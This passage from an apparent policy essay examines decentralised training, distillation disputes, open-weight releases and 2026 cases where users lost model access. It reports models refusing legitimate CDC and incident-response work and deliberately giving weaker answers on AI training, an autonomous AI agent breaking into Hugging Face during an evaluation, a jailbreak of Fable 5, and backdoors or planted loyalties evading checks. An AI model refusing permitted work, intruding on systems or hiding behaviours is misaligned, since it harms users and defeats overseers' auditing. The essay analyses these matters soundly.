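Training across many owners' machines could protect people from governments as well as from developers. Kryś and colleagues argue that if the machines coordinated among themselves, officials might find no obvious place to switch the training off. But they wrote in 2025 that no project was yet fully decentralised, and the 2026 runs still had central points. A single Pluralis program controlled which machines could join, and training would have stopped if the company had withdrawn from the first and last stages. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their results through storage at Cloudflare, an American company that a court could order to stop.

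Open participation also exposes training to many potential saboteurs. Covenant AI's software scores a contribution by checking whether it makes the model better at predicting sample text. To catch people who copy someone else's work, it also compares the improvement on the contributor's assigned text with the improvement on other text. A contribution that improved prediction while planting a backdoor could in principle pass both checks.

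Pluralis is working towards networks in which nobody can extract a complete set of weights. Each contributor would keep only a part, and the network could charge for use of the whole model and share the income, which might pay for larger training runs. But contributors couldn't run the model alone, so they would depend on the other members as a customer now depends on a host.

### Whether pooled training can catch up

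Compute for the largest decentralised training runs grew about twentyfold a year between 2020 and 2025, while compute for frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because the networks may not be able to attract enough hardware. Payment can attract a lot of hardware. Bitcoin's network, for example, has about $30 billion of equipment, enough for a frontier run. But people who buy equipment for profit tend to run it in data centres, so a network that large might do little for households.

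The two main runs of 2026 give some support to Epoch AI's doubts. Twentyfold growth from the largest runs of 2025 would mean a run of roughly 10^25 operations by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B did not exceed the range Epoch AI had reported for earlier runs, and Pluralis-8B was smaller than INTELLECT-1.

The leading developers can use all of these methods too, so Kryś and colleagues expect them to keep their lead. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but it doesn't reduce the number a frontier model needs.

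If commercial developers stopped publishing weights, universities and public bodies with their own clusters would probably be better substitutes than pooled home computers. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion weights in August 2026. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, says the project documents the entire run in public, including its data. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) puts the planned total at 2.7 × 10^24 operations over about three months, on 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each. That total is almost six times Covenant-72B's, and the run uses fewer than 800 chips in a conventional cluster. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes pre-training a model with about a trillion weights on shared public machines in Europe.

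### Training that consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware much better than pre-training does, because much of the work is having the model attempt problems, which is ordinary inference. Each contributor downloads the current weights, runs the model and sends back text, without exchanging data with the others.

Prime Intellect tried this in 2025 with QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how contributors' machines made 16 attempts at each of 256 mathematics and programming problems per round. A cluster the company controlled then updated the weights and sent them out again. The contributors' machines did about four times as much computing as the central cluster.

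The contributors' share of the computing would probably grow as the problems got harder, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 85 percent of groups of 16 contain no success (0.99^16), and the developer discards them. Contributors would have to run about seven groups to produce a useful one, while the central cluster would still process only the useful group.

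Sending out 62 gigabytes of new weights took 14 minutes on average. Meanwhile, the contributors kept working with weights that were two rounds old. In a test with a much smaller model, delays of up to four rounds did no harm. But a household with a 100-megabit connection would need 83 minutes for each download. Since a round lasted about 22 minutes, the household would be nearly four rounds behind before it made its first attempt. The model also doesn't fit on one 32-gigabyte gaming card without compression, and Prime Intellect's checks would detect the compression.

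Those checks are necessary because a contributor who earns rewards could save money by running a cheaper model. Each contributor submits its answers with a kind of fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. A trusted machine repeats the calculations on a random sample and compares the results. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because finished text needs only the prefill phase.

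INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on programming, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on instruction following. Kryś and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which it did worse than QwQ-32B, though they don't know whether the scattered hardware caused this. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to Alibaba's earlier reinforcement learning, which had left less room for improvement. The trial is good evidence that contributors can do most of the computing, though only weak evidence that they get a better model in return.

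Prime Intellect used a central cluster for its next model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports training on up to 512 H200s, starting from a base model that Z.ai had published. INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's own finished version of that base by 8 percent on a programming test. A small company can evidently add a lot to a published model, and could keep doing so for some time if no new ones were published. But both projects started from weights that a much better-funded Chinese company had pre-trained.

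### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation is another way to avoid most of the cost of training. A developer starts with a base model, the student, and collects questions on the subjects the student should learn. The developer sends these questions to a stronger model, the teacher, saves the answers along with any visible reasoning, and removes the answers it can tell are wrong. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, just as pre-training teaches a model to predict web pages. Finally, it tests the student and sends the teacher more questions on the subjects where the student is still weak.

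Training a student model on a stronger teacher model's solutions takes little compute because the teacher's developer has already used the compute needed to find out how to solve the problems. A student that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would have to generate about a hundred solutions to find one worth learning from, whereas a good teacher may supply one on the first request. The student's developer can also skip many of the experiments that take up most of a leading developer's research compute.

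Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's accusation that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each contained 2,000 tokens, MiniMax would have had 26 billion tokens of training text. A student model that uses 32 billion weights per token could learn from all of it in about 5 × 10^21 operations, or one 20,000th of a training run of 10^26 operations. A server room with 100 H100s could do that in two days. The training would cost about $23,000 at an assumed $5 per chip-hour, and the answers would cost about $520,000 at an assumed $20 per million tokens. A big city could pay for both, but it would still need a good base model.

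Dario Amodei wrote in a July 2026 post for Anthropic that distillation lets China build much better models than its chip supply would normally allow. He said it could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or past it. One reason to expect such a limit is that a student model has nothing to copy where its teacher model fails. Another is that the teacher's owner is usually working on a better model by the time the student is ready.

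Despite this limit, a follower that does its own reinforcement learning on tasks where software checks the answers might overtake its teacher on those tasks. Amodei's estimate matches the measured lag of open-weight models, but that lag would look much the same if followers learned mainly from published papers, rumours, or just knowing that something is possible, all of which Denain and Wu list as ways to catch up. Amodei also runs a company whose competitors benefit from distillation.

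### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Michael Kratsios, the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had developed a special platform for distilling American models on a large scale (The News International 2026, *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable to build*). AI researchers objected that the evidence was missing, and some pointed to technical innovations in Kimi K3 (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

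Any distillation from Fable 5 probably played a limited part, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only about six weeks before the accusation. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable 5's answers only late in training, after most of the pre-training of its 2.8-trillion-weight model. Six weeks would still be long enough to improve Moonshot's model noticeably, since learning from answers takes little computing. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for longer.

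Outsiders can rarely determine whether a model was deliberately distilled from a stronger one just by testing it. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but a model could pick up that habit from the large amount of Claude-written text now on the web, without any deliberate distillation. The stronger model's owner has better evidence in its own records, which can show thousands of accounts sending similar questions.

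### Who controls access to the teacher

Every follower that distils from a closed model depends on that model's owner. The owner can refuse customers from certain countries, close suspicious accounts, limit the number of questions, or hide the model's reasoning and return only the final answer. It can't stop distillation completely while it sells to the public, because a follower can spread its questions over many accounts and any customer can save the answers. It could prevent distillation of its best model by keeping that model for internal use. Governments can also act against distillation, and Amodei wants them to do so when it happens on an industrial scale.

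A city that tried to stop depending on a supplier by distilling its model would be easier to stop than a company that hides behind thousands of accounts. The city would probably use its own name, and it would have a contract to lose. The supplier could end the plan by cutting off the service the city was trying to replace.

Open weights remove that dependence, apart from any conditions in the licence. A city with Kimi K3 on its server could have it write thousands of answers about local housing rules, check a sample, and use the answers to fine-tune a small model that residents run on their laptops. Fine-tuning a small model is about the only kind of training that such a city, or a household, can easily afford alone. If Moonshot never published another model, the city could still repeat the process whenever the rules changed, but it would be training each new small model on answers from a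 2026 model.

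## Cases where users lost or contested control of a model

In several disputes in 2026, users lost a model or fought over who controlled it. The table shows who had practical control in three of them.

| Case | Who owned the hardware | Who held the weights | Who could stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Anthropic and its cloud partners | Anthropic, the cloud companies, and the US government through either |
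| The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, from February 2026 | The Pentagon, its contractors and cloud companies | The Pentagon's side held delivered copies, and Anthropic kept the originals | The Pentagon and its partners |
| Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face and anyone else who had downloaded them | Hugging Face |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

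Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and customers adopted it quickly. Vercel runs a service that passes software companies' requests to AI hosts. Within four days of the release, the service's customers were sending Fable 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model (Vercel, *AI Gateway Production Index*, 2026).

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

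Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, the same day because it couldn't reliably check a user's nationality in real time, according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, adds that customers of all nationalities share the same cloud service, which made it impractical to block only foreigners.

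The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

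Amazon, which owns many of the chips Anthropic uses, helped bring about the order. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon's researchers had used Fable to get information about conducting a cyberattack. According to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), a chief executive then called the Treasury Secretary. Amazon apparently only had to warn the government, not threaten to cut off Anthropic's servers.

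Customers who had bought Fable through another company also lost access. The State of AI lists Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry and GitHub Copilot among the services that lost the model at the same time. Running sessions began to fail. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told customers that the company didn't know if or when the model would return. These customers couldn't keep using the model by switching hosts, as someone who rents chips for an open-weight model can, because every host needed Anthropic's permission to offer Fable.

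### What a server would have saved

Owning chips would not have let users keep running Fable, because Anthropic never released the weights. They could have run a weaker open-weight model instead, but on the evening of 12 June their options did not yet include GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that became the obvious substitute, which Z.ai published five days later.

Most customers could switch to Opus 4.8 without buying hardware, because Anthropic's other models stayed online. If a city valued a year of Fable at 100 and a year of Opus at 90, it lost about half a unit of value (10 × 19/365) over the 19 days from 12 June to 1 July, plus the trouble of switching. A server running an open model worth 70 after costs would not have reduced that loss.

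A wider order would have made the city's server more useful. Even if the government had suspended every closed American model, the city could have rented an open-weight one. It would have needed its own chips only if the companies hosting open-weight models had also failed, or if its data was too sensitive to send to them. The suspension showed that a government can remove a hosted model in an evening, but it was too narrow to test most of the protection that owning hardware provides.

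Publishing Fable's weights on 9 June would have made a larger difference, because neither the order nor Anthropic's later fix would have affected copies people had already downloaded. Anthropic got the controls lifted after adding new classifiers, programs that screen prompts, which it says block the reported jailbreak in the vast majority of cases. Users of downloaded copies could have kept using the jailbreak, even if it had been as dangerous as the government feared.

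The government also influenced who got a model back first. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, about 100 according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). A hospital in Berlin could not have joined this group by owning hardware. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day.

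Anthropic also made promises that outlast the suspension. GovConWire reports that the company will expand government partners' access to models for testing before release and will quickly tell them about serious jailbreaks. This gives the government more knowledge of future models than users have, and perhaps more influence over their release.

### Whether customers moved to open-weight models

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of traffic on the routing service OpenRouter fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable's release to 17.6 percent in the last week of June. It concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. Its weekly table shows GLM rising from zero to 6.7 percent.

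The daily figures in the same analysis point to a different cause. Before the suspension, Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter. In the three days after Fable disappeared, it handled between 36 and 50 billion. Two of those days were a weekend, but Monday was also below the earlier average. GLM's traffic then jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June, the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. If customers had moved mainly because they lost Fable, some of the increase should have come sooner. (The weekly table's zero is also wrong for GLM as a whole, because it seems to leave out GLM-5.1, which had between 1 and 2 percent of the traffic.)

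The investor Tunguz finds that token volume on OpenRouter surges after launches as developers try out the new models. The suspension may have made developers more curious about GLM-5.2, but these data can't separate that effect from the usual launch surge.

Anthropic's fall also looks smaller when measured from the week before Fable's release, because the release week was unusually good for Anthropic. Customers sent Anthropic's models roughly 4.6 trillion tokens through OpenRouter in the week before the release, and 5.63 trillion, over a fifth more, in the last week of June, when Fable was offline. Anthropic's share fell below its earlier 19.1 percent because OpenRouter's total traffic had grown by a third.

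Vercel's figures are similar. Open-weight models handled 29 percent of its tokens in June, up from 11 percent in April, but most of the growth came from DeepSeek, not GLM-5.2. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65 percent in May to 61 percent in June, about its April level. Open-weight models accounted for less than 4 percent of spending, so customers were still sending their most expensive work to closed models.

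Neither service records traffic from models running on customers' own chips, so none of this traffic came from them. Vercel's 29 percent counts only the models that four Chinese developers serve themselves. A customer who switched from Fable to one of these models became less exposed to an American order and more exposed to a Chinese one.

The suspension was also a mild test of customers' dependence on the model. Fable had been available for only three days, and *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester's view that few companies had yet built it deeply into their systems. If Anthropic had lost a model that customers had relied on for a year, far more of them would have had to change their software, and more might have left permanently.

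### The Pentagon's fear of its supplier

The Pentagon was much more powerful than any of Fable's ordinary customers, and it had more control over its copies of Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used a version called Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. When a model ran on the department's own systems, Anthropic handed it to the department or its main contractor and had no further role in running it.

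In late 2025 the two sides began negotiating a new deployment. The department demanded permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless the company agreed within three days. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, under which the government might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court noted that these threats contradict each other, because invoking the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the label treated it as a danger.

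Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label. The department gave itself up to six months to remove Claude.

The department's case rested on a four-page memo by its under secretary, Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. According to Lawfare, the government was also concerned that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products to enforce its own moral views.

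Anthropic answered that it can't reach a deployed copy or see how the department uses it. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model, which cloud companies and the department test before anyone may use it. Anthropic's ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was only a contract clause, which it had no technical means to enforce.

The government didn't dispute this evidence in California, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 27 August, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and that the label had no reasonable basis.

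A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate label under a different law, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority thought it didn't matter whether Anthropic had a remote switch, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the department, the judges wrote, can't use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". The judges also found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Deutscher, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*).

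The rulings differ mainly because they apply different laws. The law in the California case defines the risk as that of an adversary who might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The appeals court read the 2018 law in its case as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, even with good intentions. Judge Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" implied deception and so didn't describe a company that openly enforces the limits in its contract. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

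The majority's point about new versions seems right, and it applies equally to a city that runs an open-weight model and waits for someone else to train a better one. The city, though, couldn't threaten its supplier with the Defense Production Act.

Anthropic's reliance on testing addresses part of the fear well. If a new version refused to plan an air strike, the department's testers would probably notice before approving it. They would be less likely to find a deliberately hidden behaviour, since auditors struggled to find the planted loyalties in the experiments described earlier. But nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had hidden anything, and the same doubt applies to whichever company replaces it.

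### What self-hosting would have changed for the government

The Pentagon already had most of what people hope to get from self-hosting, including private use and a copy its supplier couldn't reach. Owning more chips would have changed little. An open-weight model with a permissive licence would have avoided the contract dispute. GLM-5.2, for example, has the MIT licence, which doesn't limit what people use a model for. The department could also have fine-tuned such a model to stop unwanted refusals. But it would have given up some performance.

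The department's actual alternative to Anthropic was its competitors. Hegseth said in the February meeting that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. That made it easier to break with Anthropic, but the government still seemed reluctant to give up the best model. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally approved the label, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he thought they were "very close". In April, after Anthropic announced its new Mythos model, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

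Federal employees outside the military also lost Claude, although their agencies had no part in the dispute. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services was still asking staff to identify what depended on Claude and what could replace it. By the end of that week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems.

Running a closed Anthropic model on an agency's own machine wouldn't have helped these employees, because the President's order told the agencies themselves to stop using it. An open-weight model from another developer would have escaped the order, but only because the order named Anthropic. The government could issue a similar order about any model, including a Chinese open-weight one. Self-hosting therefore gives an office much less protection against orders from its own head than against actions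 by its supplier.

The appeals ruling remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Why Hugging Face ran its own model

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets for download, discovered an intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion and reached some internal datasets and login credentials. A few days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its own models.

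Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse records of the attack with closed models, through their developers' APIs, to find out what the intruder had done. The developers' guardrails blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and malicious code. The team then used GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, as The Stack reports.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named Claude Opus and Fable as the models that had refused. This was about two weeks after Fable returned with tighter limits on cybersecurity work. Those limits may have contributed to the refusals, but they probably weren't the only cause, because Fable had strong safeguards from the start and Opus refused too.

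Because GLM-5.2's weights were public, Hugging Face could use the model without a developer's filter in front of it. Hugging Face also ran the model itself, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. A copy hosted by another company might have done the analysis too, but the credentials would have gone to that company during a security emergency. A private server rented from a cloud company would have offered much of the same protection as an owned one.

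GLM-5.2 was weaker than the best closed models, but the team could still use it to analyse records after the break-in, even in a version compressed by Nvidia. That task requires a roughly fixed level of capability, because the records don't change in response to the investigation. A weaker model could have been a serious handicap in stopping the intruder during the attack, because the intruder could have responded to the team's actions.

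The closed developers OpenAI and Anthropic also run programmes that give approved organisations access to their most capable models for security work, according to SC Media. Such a programme could have helped Hugging Face if it had already joined, but a company that has just found an intruder may not have time to apply. The same article quotes a security specialist who still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models block more legitimate analysis. This option depends on Anthropic continuing to offer Opus 4.6.

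Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and the Brookings essay argues for them, so both have a reason to favor this story. The account of the refusals is still credible because the specialist in SC Media independently reports the same problem. The case is a limited success for self-hosting, since Hugging Face had suitable hardware and expert staff, which a small charity usually doesn't have.

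### Limits that developers set themselves

Developers also restrict customers without a government order. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to the California court, the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem, but still described it as "almost resolved" in an email during the later Pentagon negotiations.

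There is no evidence in the case that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly, but the agency still had to wait for the company to make an exception. With an open-weight model on its own server and staff who could retrain it, the agency could have started fixing any refusals itself.

Anthropic changed the terms for Fable's customers when the model returned in July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the company began sending some routine coding tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8 and planned to let subscribers spend only half of their usage allowance on Fable, charging them for anything beyond that. After complaints, it extended full access until 12 July. Anthropic had reasons for some of these changes, including the government's concerns about hacking, but customers could only accept them, complain or leave.

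Fable launched with two conditions. Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which matters to a newspaper with confidential documents. Fable also gave deliberately weaker answers about how to build powerful AI models. Developers may have safety reasons for this limit, but it also lets the owner of a leading model withhold help from people who want to train a competing one.

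### How far these cases generalise

All of these cases involve Anthropic's models and American institutions, and most happened within a few months, so they are poor evidence of how often users lose a model or how other governments would behave. They also became public because something went wrong, and a list of disputes tends to miss the benefits of an outside option. For example, when a supplier drops a planned price rise because its customers could leave, the customers may never hear about it.

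The strongest objection to private ownership was that a state can seize the machine or intimidate its owner. These cases don't test that objection, because no government tried to stop anyone from running weights they had already downloaded. Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own systems without asking permission, but no official had forbidden it.

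## Whether new open-weight models will keep coming

Hugging Face could turn to GLM-5.2 in July 2026 because Z.ai had published the weights a few weeks earlier and no government had stopped it. People who run their own models can only get better ones if developers keep publishing weights and governments keep allowing it. Some developers have changed their minds about publishing, and officials in both Washington and Beijing have considered limits.

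### Why developers give models away

A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then gives it away expects to profit elsewhere. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) mentions the strategy of making a complement cheap. Complements are products that people buy together, such as cars and petrol. If models cost little, customers have more to spend on the chips and cloud servers that run them. Nvidia, which sells the chips, publishes its Nemotron models along with much of their training data.

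Amazon followed this logic when it released Amazon Ergo on 1 December 2026. Fried (2026) explains in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* that Amazon can give the model away and still make money running it. Customers may run Ergo anywhere, but Amazon develops its models and chips together, which makes its own cloud an attractive place to run it.

Amazon's prices show that it risks little business by publishing. It charges $3 per million output tokens. A server with eight H100s, just big enough to hold Ergo, costs about $29,000 a month at the $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier. That would buy 9.7 billion output tokens from Amazon, ignoring the charge for input. A city with 10,000 employees would have to generate almost a million output tokens per employee every month before its own server became cheaper. Most customers will therefore pay a host, often Amazon.

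Amazon also had no leading closed model to protect. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solved 65.4 percent of private coding tasks drawn from the company's businesses, while Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 solved 85.3 percent. On the longest tasks, Ergo solved 20.5 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 solved 72.6 percent. A company so far behind would struggle to charge frontier prices, and Amazon already earns money by selling access to Anthropic's models.

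Publishing open weights can also win a company influence. Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the Llama models gave Meta a say in how other developers built AI, even while its rivals earned more by selling closed models. Nolan adds that openness gives Meta a political argument for why users and government should support it.

Governments have their own reasons to want companies to publish model weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy described a plan to combine cheap technology exports with ties that are hard to break. In the United States, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was advancing in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances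 new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Competition between the two countries currently helps people who run their own models, since each country wants the world to build on its technology.

### Why developers stop

Meta changed course twice in 2026. It had published its Llama models since February 2023, but in April it released Muse Spark, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes as its first model without open weights. On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a family of small models for laptops, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI.

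Meta released the larger model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. It has 816 billion weights and, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The release fulfilled Meta's promise, but by then the company had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said the company generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

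Nolan suggests that Meta may have returned to open weights to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This fits a simple theory that companies publish weights while they are behind and stop when they have something people will pay for. Alibaba fits the theory too. Alderson had already noticed that Alibaba was releasing more of its Qwen models through its own API first, and some only there. In mid-November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and didn't publish the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

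Airbnb's use of Qwen shows why Alibaba might have lost patience with releasing weights for free. Customised Qwen models on American servers handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with Airbnb's guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. But Airbnb has paid Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Moonshot is the main exception to the theory. It published Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K3 a year later, when it was only about five points behind the best closed model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights 12 days later. Such a delay lets a developer be the model's only seller for a time. If the delay grew from days to months, Moonshot could still call its models open, but people who run their own copies would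 fall further behind.

Alderson wrote when Meta had stopped releasing open-weight models, and he feared that most of the best open-weight developers would do the same within a year. He thought China might merge its AI companies, as it had merged its train makers. Meta has since resumed releasing open-weight models and Amazon has started, so he was too pessimistic about the number of developers. He was closer to right about quality, because Meta and Alibaba now withhold the weights of their strongest models.

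### What the licences take back

Developers can also publish a model and still charge their most important users. Lambert lists several licences of this kind. The licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require a company that sells access to the model to make a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had the permissive MIT licence, but the licence for GLM-5.3, published in August, requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these conditions.

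A household or a city office would never reach these thresholds, but the hosts they might rent from could. Competition among hosts keeps open-weight models cheap for people without servers. If each large host had to pay Moonshot a share, the price would rise, and Moonshot could refuse a host altogether. A city with its own chips would be unaffected, so it has a somewhat better reason to own them than it did when every host could offer every model freely.

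### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and alarmed American officials and companies because it approached the performance of the best American models at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distillation. Other reports suggested that officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

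On 24 July, a group of companies published a letter against such restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories. Google and OpenAI signed after first staying out, but Anthropic didn't sign.

The strongest argument in Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is about concentration. If a whole economy relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure, and outsiders can't detect some of the ways it might fail. With open weights, many independent teams can look for flaws and build safeguards. Defenders also need models about as capable as those their attackers use. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They would address this risk with rules aimed at demonstrated harms.

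Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that a ban that applied to American businesses would not address the danger, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models. He asked instead for controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

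His best argument is that a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. A developer could block such requests to a hosted model, but not to downloaded copies. The letter's claim that wide access helps defenders may be true of software, where a defender can install a fix in hours, but not of pandemic viruses.

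There is already some evidence on hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee says that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model for a few thousand dollars of computing. It also cites a September test by an American developer in which Z.ai's newest open-weight model built complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. An attacker who broke into several South Korean banks that autumn reportedly used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. But Hugging Face also needed an open model to investigate its own break-in. These cases don't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models, even for software.

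Companies on both sides of the dispute have commercial interests at stake. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft sell the hardware that open models run on, while Anthropic sells closed models. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out that Google and OpenAI also depend on selling closed models, so their signatures committed them to very little.

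Anthropic's proposals could still substantially reduce the supply of open-weight models. If a closed model fails a safety test, its developer can add filters and monitoring and try again. Developers of open-weight models have fewer ways to pass, because users can remove the filters. A test that treats both kinds of model equally would therefore probably stop more open releases. Amodei thinks testing should establish whether open models are riskier, rather than a decision in advance, and he supports exempting less capable models. With that exemption, people with fixed needs would lose little, but those who need to keep up with an opponent could lose the more capable models they want most.

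### Washington's worry about dependence

The chairmen of two House committees published a joint report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. The press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The chairmen compare the models with telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

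DoorDash, a food delivery company, gave the committees the most useful evidence on how hard it is to switch models. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months. In the earlier example of the city, the same delay raised the most a supplier could extract from 30 to 65.

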